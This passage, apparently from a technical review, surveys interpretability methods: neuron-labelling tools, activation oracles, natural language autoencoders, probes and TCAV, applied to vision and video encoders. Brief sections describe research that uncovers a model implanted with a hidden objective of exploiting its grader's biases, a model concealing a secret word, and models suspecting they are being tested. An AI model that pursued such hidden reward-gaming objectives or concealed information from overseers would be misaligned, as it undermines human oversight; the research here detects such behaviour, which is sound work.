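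In a video transformer, a unit that overlaps little with a concept may still detect it, because attention can carry a feature to distant tokens. Units with low overlap therefore need the earlier test of hiding parts of the input. Kowal and colleagues found that video transformers tolerate the loss of a single concept, so removing units may be less informative than it was in VGG-16. Researchers would probably have to simultaneously remove all the units that match a concept, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random units.

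## Describing units and activations in free language

Even a long list of concepts will lack the right words for some units, but a language model can write labels that aren't on the list. Researchers use language models to label single units or features and to translate whole activation vectors into text. These tasks need different evidence. A label for a unit or feature should hold for many inputs, whereas the text for an activation vector describes one input at one point in the network, where many features may be active together.

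### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, removed the need for hand-labelled images. It uses CLIP to score how well a text fits an image, and works in four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled images and a long list of words.
2. Use CLIP to score every word against every image.
3. Run the images through the network under study and record the unit's activation for each.
4. Label the unit with the word whose scores best match the activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly.

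CLIP-Dissect labels a unit "dog" if "dog" scores high on the same images that activate the unit. Adding a word to its list of possible labels takes almost no work, since nobody has to mark where the concept appears. But it can only choose labels from that list. It also compares whole images, so it can confuse a concept with whatever usually appears beside it. Two methods from 2026 aim to address these problems. LINE deals with the limited list, and Contrastive Semantic Projection deals with the confusion between concepts that appear together.

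### LINE: propose a concept, draw it, measure the response

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) connects a small language model, an image generator and the network under study in a loop. The loop starts with a scoreboard of ten class names from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five are the classes that activate the unit most strongly, and the other five are random.

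The language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, for instance, it might propose "red fruit". The generator draws five realistic pictures of the concept with varied camera angles and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures, which goes on the scoreboard for the next round. After ten rounds, the language model tries to generalise from the three best concepts, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept. The method needs the unit's activations but not the network's weights.

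For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop moved from these to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly than either.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units in each of six networks on the CoSy benchmark. CoSy generates new pictures of each label and measures how well the unit's activation separates them from other images. The score is an AUC (the AUROC used earlier), so 0.5 is chance. The competing methods included INVERT, which searches labelled images for combinations of concepts, and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which captions the image regions that activate a unit and has a language model summarise the captions. A software bug affected DnD on the two transformers, so the table omits those results.

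| Network | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | – |
| ResNet18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |

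LINE's largest gains over the best rival were 0.15 on ImageNet (for ViT-B/16) and 0.05 on the scene dataset Places365. The CoSy benchmark favours LINE, because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy tests the labels on pictures from the same generator. When the researchers used a different generator for the search, LINE's scores fell but stayed above its rivals'.

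Another test, on real photographs, correlated a unit's activation with how well its label fits each photograph, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE had the highest average correlation, at only 0.047. On the four convolutional networks, where the bug didn't affect DnD, DnD averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. LINE is therefore clearly better at finding a concept that excites a unit, but not clearly better at describing the unit's whole range of activations.

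The scoring rule helps explain this. If pictures of a broad concept are a mixture of pictures of narrower ones, their average activation can't exceed that of the highest-scoring narrow concept. For example, if a unit averages 8 on hens and 6 on ducks and sparrows, "bird" scores between 6 and 8, and LINE returns "hen", although the unit responds well to all three. In a longer run of 20 rounds, the generalising step produced only 4 per cent of the winning labels. The full scoreboard is therefore more informative than the winning label alone. It can also reveal a polysemantic unit, although the search sometimes explores only one of the unit's concepts.

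On average, the language model proposed the best label for 25 per cent of units. Zaigrajew and colleagues present this as the share of concepts that a fixed vocabulary missed. For most of the other units, the best label found was still an ImageNet class name. Three of the six networks had learned to recognise those classes, so the starting list suited them unusually well. The language model's share might be higher for VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2, which learned without class names. But a poor starting list can also mislead the search. LINE never found "graduation attire" for one feature because none of the ImageNet names on its scoreboard were related to it.

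Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited the named object out of real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding unit almost to zero. This is better evidence than a match with generated pictures, because the rest of the scene stays the same. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts, so a failed test didn't always mean the label was wrong.

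### Showing the labeller what does not activate the unit

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds to cobwebs. Nearly all the images that activate it most also contain a spider, so other methods label it "spider" or "garden spider". To correct this, the researchers add contrastive examples. For each of the 30 images that activate a unit most, they find the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. For the cobweb feature, these were pictures of spiders and insects without webs.

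They use the contrasts in two places. To generate candidate labels, they show a vision-language model a grid of nine activating images and a grid of nine contrasts, and ask what appears only in the first grid. For 200 features of a sparse autoencoder, this method produced 529 distinct labels out of 600, compared with 390 when they showed it only activating images. The new labels also matched the features' activations better for all but one of the models tested.

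To choose among the candidates, the researchers remove what an activating image shares with its contrast:

$$v=\phi^{+}-\gamma\,\langle\phi^{+},\phi^{-}\rangle\,\phi^{-}$$

Here *φ*⁺ and *φ*⁻ are the CLIP vectors of the activating image and its contrast, both scaled to length one, and *γ* sets how much to remove. The method sums the vectors *v* over all pairs, weighted by activation, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the sum.

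Suppose a unit responds to cartons, but the images that activate it most show cats in cartons. Let the first coordinate stand for "carton" and the second for "cat". The activating image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and its contrast, a cat without a carton, has (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. Subtraction changes the activating image's vector to (0.6, 0) with *γ* = 1 and to (0.6, 0.4) with *γ* = 0.5, so "carton" scores higher in both cases.

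The table shows results for 200 ResNet-50 units. The score is the unit's average activation on generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its maximum on real photographs. Bouanani and colleagues extended SemanticLens by adding the subtraction.

| Candidate labels | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Contrastive Semantic Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k class names | 31.1% | 28.2% | 34.4% |
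| Plus labels generated from activating images | 36.4% | 32.4% | 39.1% |
| Plus labels generated with contrasts as well | 38.9% | 34.1% | 41.2% |

Giving CLIP-Dissect better candidate labels raised its score by 7.8 points, while switching from CLIP-Dissect to the projection raised it by two or three points. The easiest way to improve an existing method is therefore to have a vision-language model suggest labels. In the last row, the projection assigned a generated label to 95 of the 200 units, although the list of class names was far longer than LINE's.

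The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasts were other animals in the same habitat, so the method suppressed everything to do with animals and returned "elephant tree", a plant. Setting *γ* to 0.5 restored "African elephant". The problem was worse in a network for skin lesions, where the activating images and their contrasts had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves only 28 per cent of the vector's original length, and much of what remains may be incidental.

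Like LINE, the method works best on a unit's highest activations. On natural photographs, an older method called Linear Explanations, which fits labels to all of a unit's activations, correlated better with the unit's behaviour on new images.

All these methods describe what activates a unit, which may differ from what the unit contributes to later layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a language model neuron that adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neurons in a video transformer's MLP also add to the token vector, and neither LINE nor the projection would name what they add.

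### When the examples are clips

Zaigrajew et al. and Bouanani et al. tested their methods only on still images. In the V-JEPA 2 study described earlier, Tjitrahardja named the features by inspecting clips.

The main obstacle to using these methods on video is that CLIP processes one image at a time. A common workaround is to average its vectors over the frames of a clip, but this discards their order, so a clip played backwards has the same vector as the original. Reversal would be an ideal contrast for a unit that responds to "moving left", since it changes the motion and keeps every frame. But with *φ*⁺ = *φ*⁻ and *γ* = 1, the projection leaves a zero vector. The method would need a model that matches text with whole clips and is sensitive to frame order.

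LINE would need a video generator that gets motion right. If the generator shows a hand moving right when the prompt specifies left, the unit's weak response would count against the correct label. Computing time is also a concern, since image generation already takes 88 per cent of LINE's. LINE generates up to 105 pictures per unit, and at that rate, labelling the 1,024 coordinates of one ViT-L layer would take over 100,000 generated clips.

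Averaging the activation over the whole input, as LINE does for convolutional networks, would also hide short events. Over V-JEPA 2's 32 time steps, a unit that outputs 10 once and 0 otherwise would average about 0.3, less than a unit with a constant output of 0.5. Taking the maximum over time avoids this but does not distinguish a brief response from a sustained one. The labeller should therefore see both the clip and the unit's activation over time.

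### Activation oracles

A unit's label describes only that unit, not what else is active in the same vector. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic described activation oracles, language models that take activation vectors as input and answer questions about them.

An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, the language model under study. The researchers write a prompt that contains a question, the vectors' layer number and a placeholder for each vector. While the oracle processes the prompt, they add each vector to the oracle's layer 1 activations at the matching placeholder. They train the oracle on questions with known answers. Some are about instructions given to the target, such as acting like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. The oracle also learns to predict the words before or after the point where the vector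 was taken, a task that needs no hand-made labels.

One test used a model that gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The researchers took activations from the start of the model's reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tests. The oracles' training used activations only from the original models, before the extra training that introduced the hidden information. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better.

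The main concern is that the oracle may report inferences that the target hasn't made. Suppose the target's activations encode several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the same facts and report it as the target's belief. Training on text prediction may make this worse, because the oracle can learn to recover nearby words from a vector and draw inferences from them. A linear probe has less capacity to add inferences.

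In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Oracles are also limited to the questions that someone thinks to ask.

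### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a vector without a question. It resembles a sparse autoencoder in which a passage of text takes the place of the list of active features. A verbaliser *V*, which starts as a copy of the target, receives one activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. A reconstructor *R*, built from the target's layers up to the one under study, reads only the description and produces a vector. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

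$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The error can't pass back through a choice of words, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if the reconstructor can recover the vector from them.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 generated from passages of text, guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty during the main training also helped keep the text readable. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60 to 80 per cent after the main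 training.

The researchers used five tests to check whether the descriptions also became more informative. In each test, they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder improved only from 83 to 86 per cent.

They also tested whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two parts. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

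An intervention gives better evidence that the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model wrote the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description, then reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. Some of the altered couplets were incoherent, so the edit only partly replaced the original plan.

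The choice of layer affected what the text revealed. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model implanted with the objective of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder trained just below the model's middle layer, the agents could identify this objective without seeing the training data. Text from natural language autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up the model mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents.

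### Plausible text that is wrong

Many details in the descriptions are false. According to one description, a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't name. False claims usually fit the theme of the text, so they are hard to spot for a reader who doesn't have the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description also increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

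Better reconstruction doesn't make the text more truthful, so a high share of explained variance is no reason to trust it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Although the models differ in other ways, Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder scored highest on four of the five tests of informativeness while explaining less variance than the autoencoders for the two smaller models.

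Claims about what the model believes are harder to check than claims about the input, which readers can compare with the input itself. The verbaliser, like an oracle, may also infer more than the vector contains. The researchers looked for one such belief indirectly by counting how often descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested. The descriptions flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. Making tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. In one set, however, the model's written reasoning stated this suspicion more often than the descriptions flagged it. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare conditions, but not to establish how often the model holds the belief.

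Simpler tools are less able to fabricate details, but they also provide less information. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine in *Circuits Updates*, uses a single linear map at each layer to read out individual words.

### What a video encoder would need

These translation methods were built for language models, which can already generate text. The encoders of VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 can't, so the verbaliser would have to be a separate language model trained to take their vectors as input. Captions could supply its first training examples, but a caption describes the whole clip rather than what one token represents. The verbaliser might write "a woman chops onions in a kitchen" for every token, including one that encodes only the downward motion of the knife. Reconstruction error would discourage this, because the same text can't reconstruct different vectors, but it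 wouldn't prevent the verbaliser from adding plausible false details, such as a kitchen.

The number of text tokens needed would limit such a tool to small samples. Each description takes about 500, so describing the 8,192 video tokens in one layer for a single clip would take about four million. Describing all 24 layers of ViT-L would take nearly 100 million. A researcher would have to pick a few positions, such as the tokens around a hand when it touches a cup, and compare their descriptions at several layers.

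### Two teams change their aims

Two of the largest groups in the field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team no longer focused on ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for safe AI development and judges progress by experiment. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given a day later, describes testing methods on measurable stand-ins for safety problems in current models.

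A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down, and the need to investigate why they misbehave. Fully explaining their mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has been more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

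This shift makes both teams less likely to produce a method for naming everything in a layer. Their new tools will probably be better at answering a specific question about an activation. Other researchers are still working on individual components. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in language models. They found that many neurons once dismissed as too polysemantic have concise descriptions when researchers examine their role in the network's computation.

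## Finding the layer at which a known concept can be read

Researchers often know which concept they are looking for, such as "moving left", and want to find the layer that holds it. They usually use linear probes. They label a set of clips, run the clips through the network and train one probe on each layer's activations. The concept can be read at the layers whose probes do well on new clips.

### Linear probes and what depth changes

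Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe for layer *k* as

$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

where *h*ₖ is the layer's activation vector, *W* and *b* are learned, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to give the correct labels a high probability, while the network's own weights stay frozen. This problem has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so differences between layers are unlikely to come from luck in training.

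A layer of V-JEPA 2's ViT-L produces 8.4 million activations per clip, too many for a probe trained on a few hundred clips. Researchers therefore usually average the tokens, which leaves 1,024 numbers. Averaging can hide short events, as it can in LINE.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 photograph classes it had learned to recognise. The probe's error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers, 77 per cent after the eighth and 31 per cent after the sixteenth. This steady improvement makes sense because the network was trained to separate these classes at its output. For a concept that was never a training target, probe accuracy could peak at any depth.

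The improvement comes from the concept becoming easier for a linear probe to extract, not from new information, since each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. In the toy network, suppose we want to detect an object entering from either side. The two entering events give (6, 6) and (6, −6) on units A and B, and the other three events give (−6, 6), (9, 0) and (0, 9). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. Now add a layer with the units ReLU(A), ReLU(B) and ReLU(−B). Their sum is 12 for both entering events and at most 9 for the others, so a linear probe succeeds.

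A failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains in a review of earlier work that failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe

A successful probe can also mislead, because even random layers can make data easier to classify. When Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small, untrained digit-reading network, the error still fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent at the later layers. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful baseline.

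Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

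| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The MLP probe, which has a hidden layer, was barely more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

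Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A probe on layer 1 of ELMo predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately than a probe on layer 2, but the probe on layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in layer 1, so probes there can rely more on word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that selectivity can't cleanly separate the contribution of the representation from that of the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model, so it depends on both. Selectivity still reveals when a high accuracy could come from memorisation, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a check on probes.

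For video, one could assign each kind of object a random direction, so that every cup is labelled "left" and every ball "right", whichever way it moves. A probe that does well on this task can recognise objects and recall their assigned labels. If some objects in the data usually move one way, the probe's accuracy on real directions would then be less trustworthy.

### A readable concept may go unused

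Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information. Suppose the layer after filters A and B takes input only from A. A probe could detect a still edge from B even though B has no effect on the network's output.

Trained networks can contain information that they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In an experiment summarised in *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), probes could decode a property that the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. Elazar and colleagues measured how a language model's behaviour changed when they removed the information that probes had identified. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task.

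### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues extended the probe to test how a concept affects a network's output in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained a linear classifier, a two-class probe, to separate a layer's activations for examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from those for random images. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the concept.

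The next step is to ask whether a small push along the CAV raises the network's score for a class. For input *x*, class *c* and layer *l*, the sensitivity is

$$S_{c,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,c}(f_l(x))\cdot v_l$$

where *f*ₗ(*x*) is the layer's activation, *h* computes the class score from it and *v*ₗ is the CAV. The gradient ∇*h* gives the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score, short for "testing with CAVs", is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

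$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l}=\frac{\lvert\{x\in X_c : S_{c,l}(x)>0\}\rvert}{\lvert X_c\rvert}$$

If a push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The size of each rise does not affect the TCAV score, so a consistent but tiny effect can produce a score of 1.

Even a CAV trained on random images can have a high TCAV score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain each CAV, typically 500 times, with different random images as negatives, and keep it only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the related practice of averaging the score over several random sets.

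To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, varying the share of wrong captions from network to network. They then tested each network on images without captions to see how much it had relied on them. The TCAV scores for the picture and the caption closely matched the results of this test.

A TCAV score is better evidence than probe accuracy that a network uses a concept, but computing it requires an output such as a class score. The encoders of VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 have no class scores until someone trains a classifier on top. The TCAV score then depends on both the encoder and the classifier, so a different classifier may give a different result.

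### Opposite verdicts from neighbouring layers

A TCAV score also applies only to the layer for which it is computed. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, built a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes and trained a network to recognise classes such as "solid red squares". They could detect the concept "cross" with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer tested, yet the TCAV scores suggested that "cross" counted in favour of "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, "striped" appeared to count in favour of the class "tiger" in a late layer but to have no effect in earlier ones.

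They explain this by asking when two CAVs have the same effect. Let *f* be the computation that turns the earlier layer's activation *a* into the later layer's. The two CAVs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are consistent if

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires *f* to be linear, apart from a part that repeats itself exactly with every step of *v*₁. Real layers are very unlikely to meet this condition. In ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in two layers were more consistent than random directions, but even a vector optimised for consistency left an error. The researchers suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of the same concept.

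At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23 per cent of the combinations of concept and class in the synthetic data, and for 14 per cent of those tested in ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) measures the agreement between two layers as one minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over all concepts.

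*GCAV* (2025) combines information from all layers into a single CAV for each concept. The scores then vary much less across the layers of GoogleNet, an image classifier. But the method is designed to make the layers consistent, so their consistency is not evidence that the concept means the same thing in each of them.

A CAV can also pick up a concept that merely coincides with the intended one in its examples. In one version of the synthetic data, triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set and probably didn't rely on colour. A CAV for "moving left" could similarly pick up "hand" if most of the leftward clips show hands, so the negative examples should show the same objects moving in other directions.

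### The Physics Emergence Zone

Joseph and colleagues made the most detailed layer-by-layer study of video encoders. They probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, mainly with linear probes on averaged tokens. One task used IntPhys, a set of synthetic videos in matched pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible video, an object might vanish, change shape or jump to a new path. The two videos are identical up to a breakpoint, so texture and colour do little to distinguish them.

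In all three V-JEPA 2 models, accuracy was close to chance (50 per cent) in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

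Because of this decline, anyone who uses only the last layer may miss information that is easy to read in earlier layers. When a new V-JEPA 2 predictor was trained on each layer's output, the middle layers gave the best results on a test of how surprising a video is.

They also generated 392 short videos of a single ball, with eight directions and seven speeds. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the early layers, but direction became reliably readable only in the emergence zone. Direction followed the same pattern in videos with several moving objects. However, a probe for direction may partly read positions.

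A probe that detected shuffled frames showed the same jump at one third of the depth, but probes for object counting, photograph classes and action labels did not. General depth effects therefore don't explain the transition, and the results suggest that it concerns tasks in which events must fit together over time.

In ViT-L, the early layers before the zone already hold weak traces of direction. These are tied to particular places in the frame, and a probe on averaged tokens can combine them with moderate success. Between layers 7 and 8, direction suddenly becomes readable from individual tokens, and from about there on, a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half. It is therefore more accurate to say that direction becomes position-independent at layer 8 than that layer 8 detects direction.

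Attention to nearby tokens seems to produce this change. Joseph and colleagues blocked this attention only in the emergence zone, for tokens within three patches and one time step. The variance in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97 to 14 per cent, while accuracy in classifying photographs fell only from 33.7 to 33.1 per cent. Blocking attention across up to three time steps instead lowered accuracy on IntPhys from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent.

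### Separate subspaces and a circular code

Direction and physical plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the network might compute plausibility from its representation of direction. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces that the probes use. The average angles between the plausibility subspace and those for direction and speed were between 69 and 83 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap.

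This overlap is no greater than expected by chance. A random subspace of *k* dimensions in a layer of *d* dimensions captures on average a share *k*/*d* of any other subspace. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the expected overlap was 13.3 per cent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 per cent. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the two tasks don't share a representation. The angles show that direction and plausibility are stored separately, but a network could still compute plausibility from direction in a nonlinear step and store the result in new dimensions.

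Direction itself has a circular structure. For each neuron in the MLPs, the researchers fitted

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1\cos\theta+\beta_2\sin\theta$$

where *θ* is the ball's direction and *y* is the neuron's activation. The fitted curve peaks at the neuron's preferred direction. By the end of the emergence zone, most neurons fitted this curve well, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. Speed had no such organisation.

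Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions that direction occupies by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used from the activations, and repeating this on what remained until new probes failed. Direction occupied about 40 to 50 dimensions in the emergence zone, far more than the two that a circle needs, and up to 80 near the output. Plausibility occupied about 20.

This explains why steering along one probe direction had so little effect in the experiment described at the start. In a stricter version, the researchers steered the activations of new clips towards 90 degrees and measured the result with a probe trained separately from those used for steering. Before steering, that probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Steering with up to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while 20 probes, with two dimensions each, reduced it to 11.9 degrees.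 A CAV for "moving left" would capture only a small part of this code.

### Two studies with different curves

Two other studies found different curves for physical plausibility. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) found it most accessible at middle to late depth. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) found an almost flat curve over the first half of a small VideoMAE.

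| | Joseph and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues | Alam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Three V-JEPA versions, two VideoMAE versions, LTX-Video | VideoMAE-base |
| Benchmark | IntPhys | IntPhys2, MVP | IntPhys |
| Layers probed | All | Four per network | All 12 |
| Probes on averaged tokens | Linear | Linear, MLP | Linear |
| Probes on separate tokens | Attention-based | Attention-based | None |
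| Most readable | Middle third | Middle to last layer | Layers 0 to 5 |

Punzo and colleagues' best-known curve is for V-JEPA 2 on MVP, a collection of pairs of similar videos where only one video in each pair is physically plausible. With an MLP probe, the score rose from 51.6 per cent at a quarter of the depth to 86.3 per cent at the last layer. A pair counts only if the probe gets both videos right, so independent guesses would score 25 per cent, and a probe that gave both videos the same answer would score zero. The starting score is far above both, so V-JEPA 2 already has readable information about these pairs before the emergence zone.

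Their results on IntPhys2 are much closer to those of Joseph and colleagues. Each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and it counts as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random ranking would get 16.7 per cent of scenes right. The researchers probed layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of V-JEPA 2, which has 40 layers. It scored 16 per cent at layer 10 and 54.2 per cent at layer 30. A jump around layer 13 would fall between the measurements at layers 10 and 20.

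Joseph and colleagues found a decline in the later layers, but Punzo and colleagues' probes of V-JEPA 2 did best at the last layer on both MVP and IntPhys2. Both studies trained linear probes on averaged tokens, so the type of probe doesn't explain the difference, and the benchmarks are a more likely cause. Only 172 of the 4,943 pairs that Punzo and colleagues took from MVP come from IntPhys, and the others may depend on cues that stay readable in later layers. Their IntPhys2 test set had only 51 scenes, so one scene changes the score by about two points. Probing every layer of the same V-JEPA 2 model on IntPhys, MVP and IntPhys2 would show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

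The type of probe strongly affects how much can be read. At its best layer on MVP, V-JEPA 2 scored 47.9 per cent with a linear probe, 86.3 per cent with an MLP and 94.4 per cent with an attention-based probe that receives the separate tokens. Stronger probes may do more of the computation themselves, so Punzo and colleagues ran several controls. Shuffling the frames lowered the MLP's score from about 87 to 40 per cent, and repeating a single frame lowered it to 6 per cent. The MVP result therefore depends on several frames and largely on their order. On IntPhys2, however, shuffling did not change the scores of the linear and attention-based probes for V-JEPA 2.1.

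Another control, randomising the training labels, can't show how much the probe itself contributes to the score, because no probe, however powerful, can learn from random labels how to classify new videos. When Punzo and colleagues applied this control, the attention-based probe's score for V-JEPA 2 on MVP fell from 94 to 9 per cent. They take this as evidence that the probe's capacity alone doesn't explain the original score, but the control can only expose leaks between training and test data. Hewitt and Liang's control task can measure memorisation because the same words return in the test set with the same random labels, so a probe that memorises them scores higher.

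Alam's flat curve is easier to reconcile with Joseph and colleagues' results. Accuracy was 69.8 per cent at layer 0 and 70.1 per cent at layer 5, then dipped to 62.1 per cent at layer 7. Alam used the same benchmark and also averaged the tokens, but tested a VideoMAE with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Joseph and colleagues found no reliable transition in the smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 either, so the choice of network probably explains most of the difference.

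Alam trained and validated the probes on only 288 videos, so the results are also noisy. Accuracy at layer 0 varied by about 3.5 points between splits of the data, more than ten times the difference in accuracy between layers 0 and 5. The curve doesn't show anything emerging, because accuracy is already at its peak in the first layer. Alam nevertheless considers the curve consistent with a transition at one third of the depth, defining the emergence zone as all layers close to peak accuracy.

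### Steering with a CAV

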